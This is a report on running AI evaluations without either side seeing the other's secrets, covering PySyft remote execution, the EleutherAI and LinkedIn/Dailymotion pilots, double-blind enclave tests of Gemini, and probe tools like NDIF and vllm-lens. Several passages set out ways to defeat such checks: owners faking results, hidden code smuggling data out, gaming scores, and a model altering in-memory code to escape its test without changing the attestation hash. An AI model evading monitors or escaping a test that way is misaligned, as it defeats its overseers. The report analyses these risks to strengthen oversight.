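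Next, the researcher writes the analysis, tests it on the mock and submits it with a description of the project. The main choice is how much to ask for at once. A broad request saves rounds of review but is harder to check, while a narrow one may leave out the figures needed to interpret the answer. A successful test shows only that the code runs. Mistakes in the analysis are easy to miss because any result from mock data is, as OpenMined's *PySyft* warns, "completely meaningless" for the research question.

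The owner then reviews the code. OpenMined's *Part 4*, a tutorial for data owners, makes them responsible for checking that the code follows their rules on releasing data and isn't malicious. A reviewer can easily miss a leak. In the tutorial's example, a few lines of code measure how toxic GPT-2's replies are. The measuring tool normally returns a separate score for every text, so the researcher would receive 100 numbers where a reviewer might expect a single figure. The code also loads a ready-made classifier, which the reviewer can't check by reading the submitted lines. Toxicity scores are fairly harmless, but the same oversight with a different function could release the texts themselves.

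The owner can read every request or let software approve some of them. Manual review can handle any kind of analysis, but OpenMined acknowledges that it keeps researchers waiting and takes up the owner's staff time. Automatic approval is quicker but needs strict limits on what information can leave, such as a differential privacy budget. *Remote data science*, a paper on the rival tool BastionLab, argues that arbitrary code is too hard to secure, so BastionLab restricts researchers to a limited set of operations. This makes a leak less likely but rules out some of the unusual analyses that outside researchers might most want to run.

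After approving the code in principle, the owner runs it on the mock data and then on the real data. If the researcher has fixed the random numbers the code uses, the owner's mock result should match the researcher's exactly, and a match confirms that they are using the same program. The two sides also have to choose which copy of the real data to use. If the owner has deleted flagged conversations from a log, for instance, the model would look safer than it was. The request should name the dataset's version and dates and list anything the owner has removed.

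Finally, the owner inspects the real result and decides whether to release it. OpenMined's *Part 3* describes this as a check against the dataset's privacy policy. But in OpenMined's tutorials the owner sees the real result before approving the request, so an owner could reject a request because the result was embarrassing and cite privacy as the reason.

Owners can also refuse an awkward question from the start. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) point out that owners had the right to reject any research question in OpenMined's deployments up to then. They suggest legislation as a backstop, such as a proposed US law that would make social media companies provide data to projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Without such a law, an evaluator can negotiate for some of the same protection in a contract, which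 could require the owner to accept or reject the code before running it on real data, limit the reasons for withholding a result, and let the evaluator publish a list of refused questions.

### Searching a training set for three biological agents

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this procedure with OpenMined on a language model's training data. EleutherAI hosted the data and acted as its owner. The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about particular biological agents, since a model might learn something dangerous from it. The demonstration used relatively benign agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

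The collection held over 200,000 documents. Most came from the web, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied a private set with a lot of material about the three agents. The evaluator studied mock documents, then wrote, tested and submitted a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real collection and inspected the matches. It then released a summary but none of the documents.

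The program used TF-IDF, a standard way of ranking documents by keyword. In its usual form, the score of a word $t$ in a document $d$ is

$$\text{score}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A document scores highly if it often uses a word that is rare elsewhere. The method matches words rather than meanings, so it misses a document that calls the same organism by another name.

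EleutherAI measured precision (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents the search found). The last three columns of the table are rough estimates, calculated from EleutherAI's published, rounded percentages and assuming exactly 200,000 documents.

| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
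|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 16 | about 4 | about 4 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | about 7 | about 53 | about 4 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | about 13 | about 47 | about 10 |

EleutherAI says the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. The percentages suggest about 20, 60 and 60 documents for the three searches, so 60 may not be the total.

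The search for "subtilis" worked best, probably because the name has fewer written variations. EleutherAI doesn't explain the poor precision for "RSV", but RSV also stands for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which many web pages quote. Many of the missed documents described laboratory products and reagents. EleutherAI suggests choosing search terms more carefully or using semantic search, which accounts for a word's context.

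It also plays down the errors, because the aim was only to find out whether the data contained the agents. But low precision makes that answer unreliable too. At the rate in the table, the "RSV" search would have flagged about 53 documents even if the collection had contained nothing about the virus. Someone has to read the matches to know whether any are real, and here only the owner could read them.

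EleutherAI could calculate these error rates because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator working on hidden data normally has no such list. To measure precision, it would need to read the flagged documents or trust the owner's account of them. Recall is harder to measure because the missed documents are scattered among everything the search did not flag. If the "RSV" search missed four documents out of 200,000, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would have about a 2% chance of including any of them, so an honest owner could read the whole sample and find nothing wrong with the search.

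EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must measure a method's performance themselves before running it remotely. They can do this with public documents they have labelled by hand, though the error rates may change on the owner's data. EleutherAI also suggests that an owner could release a small sample for the evaluator to read. Alternatively, the evaluator could give the owner some documents to mix into a copy of the collection. The share of these that the search finds gives an estimate of recall, provided the added documents resemble the hidden ones. However, this shows the owner exactly what the evaluator is looking for.

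### Recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The largest published test of PySyft on real company data came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups. The coalition formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the attack online. It committed to investigating whether recommendation algorithms lead people towards extremist material.

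In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a project with OpenMined to build tools for such research. The project was to take about nine months and cost US$1.5 million, according to the announcement in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). OpenMined says Microsoft pledged $500,000. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost 14 months after the announcement, according to the *OpenMined* case study on the British government's website. The technical report followed in 2024.

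By the end of the phase, four outside researchers, three in the US and one in the UK, had studied data from LinkedIn and from Dailymotion, a French video platform. LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, which makes the differential privacy software the project used, each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn gave each query a privacy budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically. The researchers asked whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected the distribution of job adverts.

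Dailymotion provided 10 million video recommendation records and had its data governance team approve each query by hand. The British case study says differential privacy protected the results at both companies, but Wagh and colleagues say Dailymotion chose manual approval instead. The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's three algorithms promoted "suggestive" videos at different rates, using the company's own score for violent and sexual content. They also measured how unequally the algorithms distributed recommendations.

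They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets equal exposure and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all of it.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

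Dailymotion's main algorithm, A, handled 77% of its traffic and concentrated recommendations on a small number of videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* presents LinkedIn as more even than Dailymotion, but the comparison is loose because LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session. The difference between LinkedIn's two algorithms is small, and their margins of error overlap.

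Algorithm A recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while B and C recommended only those scoring below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think Dailymotion may have deliberately separated the content to protect advertisers or comply with regulations. The main finding, according to Beers and Toner, is that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

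The LinkedIn researchers found that technology, finance and law accounted for a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. Wagh and colleagues offer this as an example of uncovering "subtle algorithmic biases", but it could reflect who uses LinkedIn. To show that the algorithm caused the difference, the researchers would need to compare the posts it promoted with all those it could have promoted.

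None of these findings is about radicalisation, the problem that led to the project. The pilot is better evidence that companies will allow this kind of access. Beers and Toner say that it avoided an extensive legal review at Dailymotion because the researchers never saw the data. However, most of the detailed accounts come from people connected with the software. All four people who wrote the technical report give OpenMined, which makes the software, as their affiliation in the 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues. According to the British case study, written after the first phase, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

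### What Twitter and NIST announced

Twitter was supposed to provide the first demonstration. It had already published a study of how its algorithm amplified political content, but could share only summary data, which made the work harder for other researchers to repeat. Twitter said in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it would first let outsiders reproduce the findings on artificial data, and that it then hoped to share the real data, protected by privacy-enhancing technologies. The Christchurch Call announcement went further, saying that trusted partners would be able to replicate the study by the end of the first phase.

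The British case study lists only LinkedIn and Dailymotion as deployments. Beers and Toner mention a "similar" collaboration with Twitter but give no findings. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* says that outside researchers "can reproduce and validate" Twitter's findings, but it is describing the project's aims rather than reporting a result. An evaluator shouldn't count Twitter as a successful pilot without evidence of an analysis on its real data.

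In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will use PySyft and later tools to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports no evaluation and names no company that has agreed to take part. The August 2026 test of a Google model using PySyft was a separate project, and Google DeepMind (2026) does not list NIST among the partners.

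### Trusting the owner to run the code

Without further tools, the researcher has to trust that the owner ran the approved code on the real data. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the function and deposits a result for the researcher to download. Nothing in those steps would stop a dishonest owner from depositing a different result. The owner could also run the approved code on different data, such as a training set with the most dangerous documents removed.

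OpenMined describes five versions of its system and says that the simplest, which the Dailymotion study used, requires the researcher to trust that the owner hasn't faked or swapped the data. The more advanced versions add ways to verify the data. EleutherAI also lists the honesty of results as a problem for future work.

The risk of faking depends on what the owner stands to lose. EleutherAI had little reason to fake a search for a soil bacterium in its own demonstration. A company whose product launch depends on the answer has a much stronger motive, and it controls the mock data, the review and the release. The LinkedIn researchers' difficulties are mildly reassuring, because someone inventing a dataset would probably have made it look more like the mock data.

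An evaluator can make some spot checks, such as including a question whose answer it already knows from public figures. For a chatbot's logs, the evaluator could ask volunteers to type an unusual phrase several hundred times over a month, and then submit its own code to count the phrase. A count of zero would suggest that the log was incomplete or false. These checks are better at catching carelessness than fraud, since an owner could keep the volunteers' messages and delete others. When the owner has a strong motive to cheat, the evaluator should ask for joint approval inside an enclave or for proof that the agreed code ran on the agreed data.

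## Testing a secret model with secret questions

In a double-blind evaluation, the model's owner doesn't see the test questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights. The chemistry institute could test a closed model this way in an enclave that runs only code both sides have approved. Other organisations rehearsed the method in 2024 with public stand-ins, and Google and its partners carried out two double-blind evaluations of a commercial Gemini model in 2026. The 2026 trials were designed to keep the questions away from Google's staff and training data, but Google controlled so much of the software that the evaluators still had to trust the company.

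### What secrecy prevents

Trask and colleagues want to prevent deliberate copying of test questions and accidental leaks into training data. If the questions stay secret, the evaluator can reuse them on the next model and compare the scores.

Even in double-blind tests, an owner could inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be, on average, about two standard errors too high. The contract should therefore let the evaluator publish every run, or at least the number of runs.

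### When both sides have code to hide

In a double-blind evaluation, the owner and the evaluator share an enclave, so each needs protection from the other as well as from the host. This is fairly simple if they only have data to hide. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave containing a short open-source program that accepts two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation report and send in their balances.

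The millionaires are safe because they can read every line of the program. In the chemistry test, the owner's inference code may reveal how its model works, and the institute's marking code may reveal what the institute looks for in an answer. But accepting unread code is risky for both, because the owner's code could copy the questions and the institute's code could copy the weights.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret programs being built from small operations that aren't secret. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, using free software libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The owner can therefore black out the lines that show how its model combines these operations. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list. None of those functions can send data over a network, so the hidden lines can't send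 the questions to the owner. The institute can black out parts of its marking code in the same way, but its approved list must also exclude functions that could reveal the owner's secrets.

This method controls where data goes, but not what the hidden code computes. An owner could still make the model refuse more chemistry questions than the public version does, using only approved arithmetic.

Hidden marking code could also smuggle out information in the result. If the institute receives only the number of questions, out of 300, on which the model gave real help, there are 301 possible results. One run can therefore reveal at most

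$$\log_2 301 \approx 8.2 \text{ bits},$$

which is about half of one weight in the common 16-bit format. The limit is much higher if the institute receives a detailed score for every question.

The checking tool has to be reliable too. Python programs can build a function's name while they run, so a tool that only searched the code for forbidden names would miss some calls. Some numerical libraries can write files, so approving a whole library would allow too much.

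### The procedure from launch to shutdown

In the chemistry test, the full procedure would work like this.

1. **Launch.** The institute and the owner agree to run the test, and one of them rents an enclave with a GPU.

2. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks that it is running the agreed software.

3. **Mock assets.** Either side can upload a fake model or fake questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.

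4. **Upload.** The owner sends its weights and inference code, and the institute sends its questions and marking code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.

5. **Review.** Each side reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and sees the tool's confirmation that the hidden lines call only approved functions.

6. **Approval.** PySyft waits for both sides to approve the code.

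7. **Run and release.** PySyft runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

8. **Shutdown.** The enclave closes once it has sent the result.

In a double-blind evaluation, both sides commit before any result exists, unlike in OpenMined's tutorials for ordinary remote execution. The model's owner can still refuse to take part, but it can't run the test and then reject the code because it dislikes the score.

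The institute uploads its questions before it has reviewed the owner's code, so it relies on PySyft to keep them locked until the institute approves the code. It would be safer to encrypt the questions before uploading them and send the key after the review.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used only public material, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions.

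Anthropic and the institute each set up a small group of servers to hold its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The participants had to change their firewall rules before the three systems could communicate. A researcher then wrote the test using the mock assets and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how the code could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and only the researcher who started the run received the result.

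The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, even though they were all on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time, and people took up the other 96% or so. OpenMined attributed the machine time to immature software and thought more engineering would reduce it.

Twenty-eight minutes is probably close to the minimum for people who have already agreed to cooperate. That time doesn't appear to include setting up the servers or getting permission from each organisation, and nobody had a real secret to negotiate over. By 2026, Trask and colleagues considered legal agreements and code review the main obstacles to double-blind testing.

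The rehearsal also left out the hardest part of the design, because the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. Services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the attestation. Microsoft was also the cloud host, but it didn't own the model and had no obvious interest in the score.

Some participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. A simple signal would help, but the lock icon only shows that a connection is secure, not that the website is trustworthy. A similar icon for AI tests should at least identify who did the checking.

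### MedPerf, a medical precedent

Medical researchers had already faced part of this problem, because hospitals can't freely share patient records with the companies whose models they want to test. MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, lets researchers test medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. Running the model at the hospital protects patients' privacy, but it can expose the model to the hospital.

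Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Kolga and Mattson that used MedPerf to test encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave service. This setup also protects the model's developer. The Gemini trials used the same service, and Rene Kolga and Alexandros Karargyris, who worked on MedPerf, helped write the Gemini paper.

MedPerf shows that enclaves can be useful for tests between organisations, but it is a limited precedent for the chemistry test. The owner of a commercial chatbot has far more to gain from a flattering score than a hospital usually does, so the evaluator needs stronger protection against cheating.

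### The Gemini trials

Google announced the two trials on 27 August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, ran the first using questions from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own questions.

Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Trask and colleagues generously describe as "frontier-class". Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* page dates a preview of the model to June 2025, and Google had a newer version by March 2026, when it published *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*. The weights were private, so the trials protected a real commercial secret, though probably not one of Google's most valuable.

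The enclave combined an Intel TDX processor with a single H100 GPU. Google streamed the weights into it and ran the model with its own server software. That server communicated with other programs on the machine through local sockets, which don't need a network connection.

Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, so the NVIDIA GPU was a different kind of hardware. The trial paper doesn't compare the enclave's answers with the public model's. An evaluator could make this comparison by asking both some harmless questions.

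For the first trial, AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give harmful answers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 private ones in each language. The trial used a separate set, kept in reserve as a precaution, that no model had ever processed, so the questions had never passed through a model owner's API.

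The reserve questions covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even with the working groups that set the marking criteria. AVERI had representatives in those groups.

AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined says Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. The official AILuminate test marks answers with a set of specialised models, so AVERI's judgements aren't equivalent to an official grade.

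AVERI's staff must also have received the model's answers, whereas the general design sends the evaluator only summary figures. This posed little risk to Google, because anyone using the public model can read its answers. But it means the trial didn't show that an evaluator could run secret marking code next to a secret model and receive only a score, which is what the chemistry institute wants to do.

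Much less is public about the second trial. The Singapore institute used private questions designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, but the paper doesn't say who judged the answers. OpenMined directs readers to accounts by Google, AVERI and MLCommons, but lists none by the Singapore institute.

### Testing the claim of cryptographic guarantees

Isaac and colleagues say Google can "cryptographically verify" that the questions and the model both stay private. Trask and colleagues also promise "cryptographic guarantees", but acknowledge several differences between their design and the system they used.

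| What the design requires | What the trials used |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's code, except for hidden lines that call only approved functions. | Google's inference software included proprietary parts, and the partners could not inspect or restrict all of it. |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip's firmware and get the same hash. | Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, though Google published reference hashes for them. |
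| Each side checks the attestation report without relying on a central service. | Google's own services signed and verified the report. |

The unread code is the most serious problem. The questions had to be unencrypted while Gemini processed them, so Google's closed software handled them in readable form. Attestation could not show whether that software kept a copy.

This also weakens the usual argument for trusting enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection. But Google could have put the copying instructions in its own inference code without help from Intel or NVIDIA, though there is no evidence that it did.

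Any flaw in Google's closed code is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system before launch, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers get around its privacy protections. Meta had built the system specifically to keep messages private but needed outside auditors to find the problems. Nobody can rule out similar mistakes in Google's code without examining it.

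Google could also have had its attestation checked by an independent verifier. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* says that by spring 2025 Google had connected the service to one run by Intel. Trask and colleagues don't explain why the trials relied on Google's verifier instead. Using Intel's would have been an improvement, but Google would still have owned the model and run the machines, so the arrangement would still have broken the rule that the party from whom a secret is kept should not hold the machine.

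The protection was therefore uneven. Google knew its own code and controlled the data centre, so it had good reason to believe that its weights were safe. AVERI's questions were well protected against the accidental leaks that can follow a test through an API, but much less protected against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. The trials replaced a promise not to keep the questions with a promise that the closed software would not copy them, plus some technical evidence about which software was running.

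### Why the partners went ahead

Trask and colleagues say that replacing all the proprietary parts of Gemini's software would have been too much engineering work for the project. They told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI "accepted the overall setup with the enclave". They don't give AVERI's reasons or say whether the Singapore institute knowingly accepted the same limits.

AVERI's decision was reasonable if it saw the trial as a first attempt. The usual alternative, sending the questions to Google in readable form, would have been worse. Brundage, who co-wrote the trial paper, had described the general aim of AVERI's pilot projects in *The Launch of AVERI* as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

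The case is weaker for more dangerous questions. If Google copied a few reserve questions about hate speech, MLCommons would have to replace them, but a leak of a government's best questions about chemical weapons could help people make such weapons. Isaac and colleagues say that double-blind evaluations are particularly important for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies, but evaluators should be least willing to accept closed code in those cases.

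### The missing results

Neither Trask and colleagues nor the announcements from Google and OpenMined give the scores, number of questions or running times for either trial. The trials show that the partners could complete the procedure, but readers can't use them to judge how safe Gemini is.

Scores based on few questions are imprecise. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about two. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result.

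Publishing a score needn't reveal the questions. AVERI could also have run some of AILuminate's public practice questions in the enclave and reported both scores. If Gemini did much better on the public questions than on equally difficult reserve ones, that would suggest it had learned from the public set. Without such a comparison, the trials don't show whether secrecy changed the score.

There is also no independent assessment of how well the trials worked. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and the rest belong to organisations that took part.

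### Making the next trial stronger

The most useful improvement would be for the enclave to block the closed inference software from using the network or writing to disk. A small open-source program could pass questions to the model and collect its answers. The evaluator could then read that program, and most of Google's code could stay secret. Google's use of local sockets would suit this arrangement, but Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything stopped the server from opening other connections.

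The evaluator should also ask for an independent verifier and an independent host. These would be easier to arrange than a complete rewrite of Gemini's software, and they would keep the same company from owning the model, running the machine and checking the evidence.

Testing the largest models will be harder. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 25 H100 GPUs, the kind used in the trials. Data would have to travel between the H100s over links that aren't encrypted. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that even the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal how a model works. The 2026 paper proposes larger groups of machines with encrypted connections as the next step.

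Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model tried to change its weights or escape its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so a model that altered a program already in memory wouldn't necessarily change the recorded hash. Testers would need a separate monitor to detect the change and stop the machine.

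## Studying a model's internals without receiving its weights

The Gemini trials examined only what the model wrote. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognises tests may also want to study its internals, as Apollo Research recommends. This requires software that runs the evaluator's experiment alongside the model and returns only the findings. Such software works well on open models, whose weights anyone can download, but no company appears to have offered outsiders this kind of access to a closed model.

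### What researchers do with internals

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts that vector in each of dozens of layers. Researchers mainly do five things with the activation vector $h$ at a particular layer and token.

- They record $h$ while the model reads or writes a text.
- They train a probe on the recordings. The usual probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that some feature is present. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model itself doesn't change.
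- They steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.
- They trace experts. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router's choices might show that chemistry questions use experts that other questions rarely reach.
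- They compute input gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change a chosen output. These can suggest, for example, whether a refusal depends on the name of one chemical.

### A probe experiment in an enclave

Suppose the chemistry institute wants to know how many of its 300 secret questions the model recognises as a test. It collects 2,000 other prompts, half from obvious tests and half from ordinary conversations. Code in the enclave runs them through the model and records one vector for each prompt, taken at the last token from a layer about halfway through the model. If each vector has 8,192 numbers, the recordings take up about 33 megabytes. The code trains a probe on 1,600 of the prompts, checks it on the other 400, and then applies it to the secret questions.

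| Movement | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Enters from the institute | The 2,000 labelled prompts, the 300 questions, the probe code, and the choice of layer and token |
| Enters from the owner | The weights, the inference code, the program that splits text into tokens, and a connection point at the chosen layer |
| Stays inside until shutdown | The activation vectors, the finished probe, and the probe's score for each prompt and question |
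| Leaves | Three counts: test prompts correctly flagged, ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, and secret questions flagged |

The institute needs all three counts to interpret the result. Say the probe flags 180 of the 200 test prompts held back for checking, 20 of the 200 ordinary ones and 45 of the secret questions. It would flag about 10% of the questions even if the model recognised none of them, so the estimated share that the model recognised is

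$$\frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} \approx 6\%.$$

The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true share could be zero. The institute would need more prompts to reach a conclusion.

The institute also has to plan its checks in advance, because nobody will be able to browse the activations afterwards. If most of the test prompts were multiple-choice, the probe might only have learned to detect that format. The institute could train a second classifier that sees only the words of each prompt. If that classifier does just as well, the institute has learned little from the probe about the model's internal state. It could also steer the model against the probe's direction and score the model's answers again. A change in the score would suggest that the model uses the information the probe detects, especially if steering in a random direction didn't change the score.

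### Sending an experiment to a shared model

In most interpretability research, the experiment runs in the same program as the model, so the researcher needs the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate the experiment from the model. NNsight is a free programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large models.

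NNsight uses a method called deferred execution. The researcher writes code for PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, inside a marked block. NNsight records the code's operations as an "intervention graph" without running them yet. The graph includes links that read values from the model and links that write new values into it. At the end of the block, NNsight sends the graph to the server, which carries out the operations at the right moments as the model runs. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

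Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. A researcher asks the server to run the prompt "The truth is the", set three internal values in layer 16 to 10, and return the output. The change reverses the model's meaning, so it produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". It takes three lines of code to make the change and request the output, and the researcher's computer never holds the weights.

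The graph can also include gradients, training loops and changes to the weights. Its main restriction is that it can't contain a cycle, so a researcher can't calculate a change to one layer from a later value that depends on that change.

Many researchers can safely share one copy of a model because the server receives a list of operations rather than arbitrary code. Anthropic's internal research system, Garçon, accepts arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy. A list of operations should also be easier for an owner to review than an ordinary program, though a long training loop could still hide a leak.

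### NDIF's models, users and speed

In April 2026, NDIF featured four models on its website: the language models Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-j-6b, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also ask it to load other open models, including versions saved partway through training. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, and that its Workbench web application lets people run experiments without writing code. Anyone can install NNsight on their own machine.

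NDIF reports more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These figures suggest wide interest, but citations don't measure how many experiments people have run on the service.

NDIF's main speed advantage is that its models are already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with loading each model on a dedicated machine, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They timed activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another to see what information it carries. Sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

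They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at producing ordinary output, but NDIF was much faster when the researcher changed activations. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back, whereas NDIF makes the change on the server and can return a single measurement. NDIF's arrangement would also suit the owner of a closed model, because the activations could stay on the owner's machines.

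However, NDIF hosts only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation and say that companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret. Researchers use Garçon to study a closed model on a remote cluster, which supports part of that claim, but those researchers are Anthropic's own staff.

Before opening NDIF to outsiders, an owner would have to prevent researchers from saving the model's parameters. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, which stops one experiment from spoiling another but doesn't keep the parameters secret. NDIF also doesn't hide prompts from whoever runs the server, so a secret test would need an enclave as well.

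Large models are expensive and awkward to run, which limits research on their internals even when their weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, although much better open models were available. An owner that offers access to internals should therefore provide the computing power and working software too.

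### vllm-lens and very large models

The UK AI Security Institute's free tool, vllm-lens, handles larger models by adding research functions to vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. vLLM processes requests together in batches, and vllm-lens tracks which tokens belong to which request. Within one batch, it can record activations for one prompt, steer the model on another and run a third normally.

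Its developers timed three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-playing dialogue.

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM 5, in a compressed format | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

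The larger models ran on more GPUs, so the times don't measure the effect of size alone. They do show that researchers can use probes on a trillion-parameter model. The developers say such models are worth studying because researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi-K2.5 but not in smaller models.

On a single GPU, vllm-lens recorded activations 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that also uses vLLM, and it was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording. These comparisons favour vllm-lens, because its developers had tuned it on the cluster used for the tests. The developers say that a newer version of NNsight is roughly as fast as vllm-lens on one GPU.

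Though fast, vllm-lens supports a narrower range of experiments. As released, it works only with the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. That is enough for the institute's probe and for steering. It doesn't cover input gradients or a router's choice of experts, though researchers can extend the tool.

By default, vllm-lens returns the recorded activations to whoever requested them, so using it on a closed model requires separate controls. Adapting it to the owner's software may also take work, since the Gemini trials used Google's own server program rather than vLLM.

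### An interface with a controlled exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes putting this kind of tool inside an enclave, with a controlled exit to limit what leaves the enclave. The evaluator's code would request internal signals through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" without receiving the raw weights. Evaluators could then reuse their code with several companies, and each model owner would have fewer unfamiliar connections to review.

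Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a similar system. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Pour Demain's whitepaper lists four signals: recorded activations, steering, expert routing and input gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used to test the idea.

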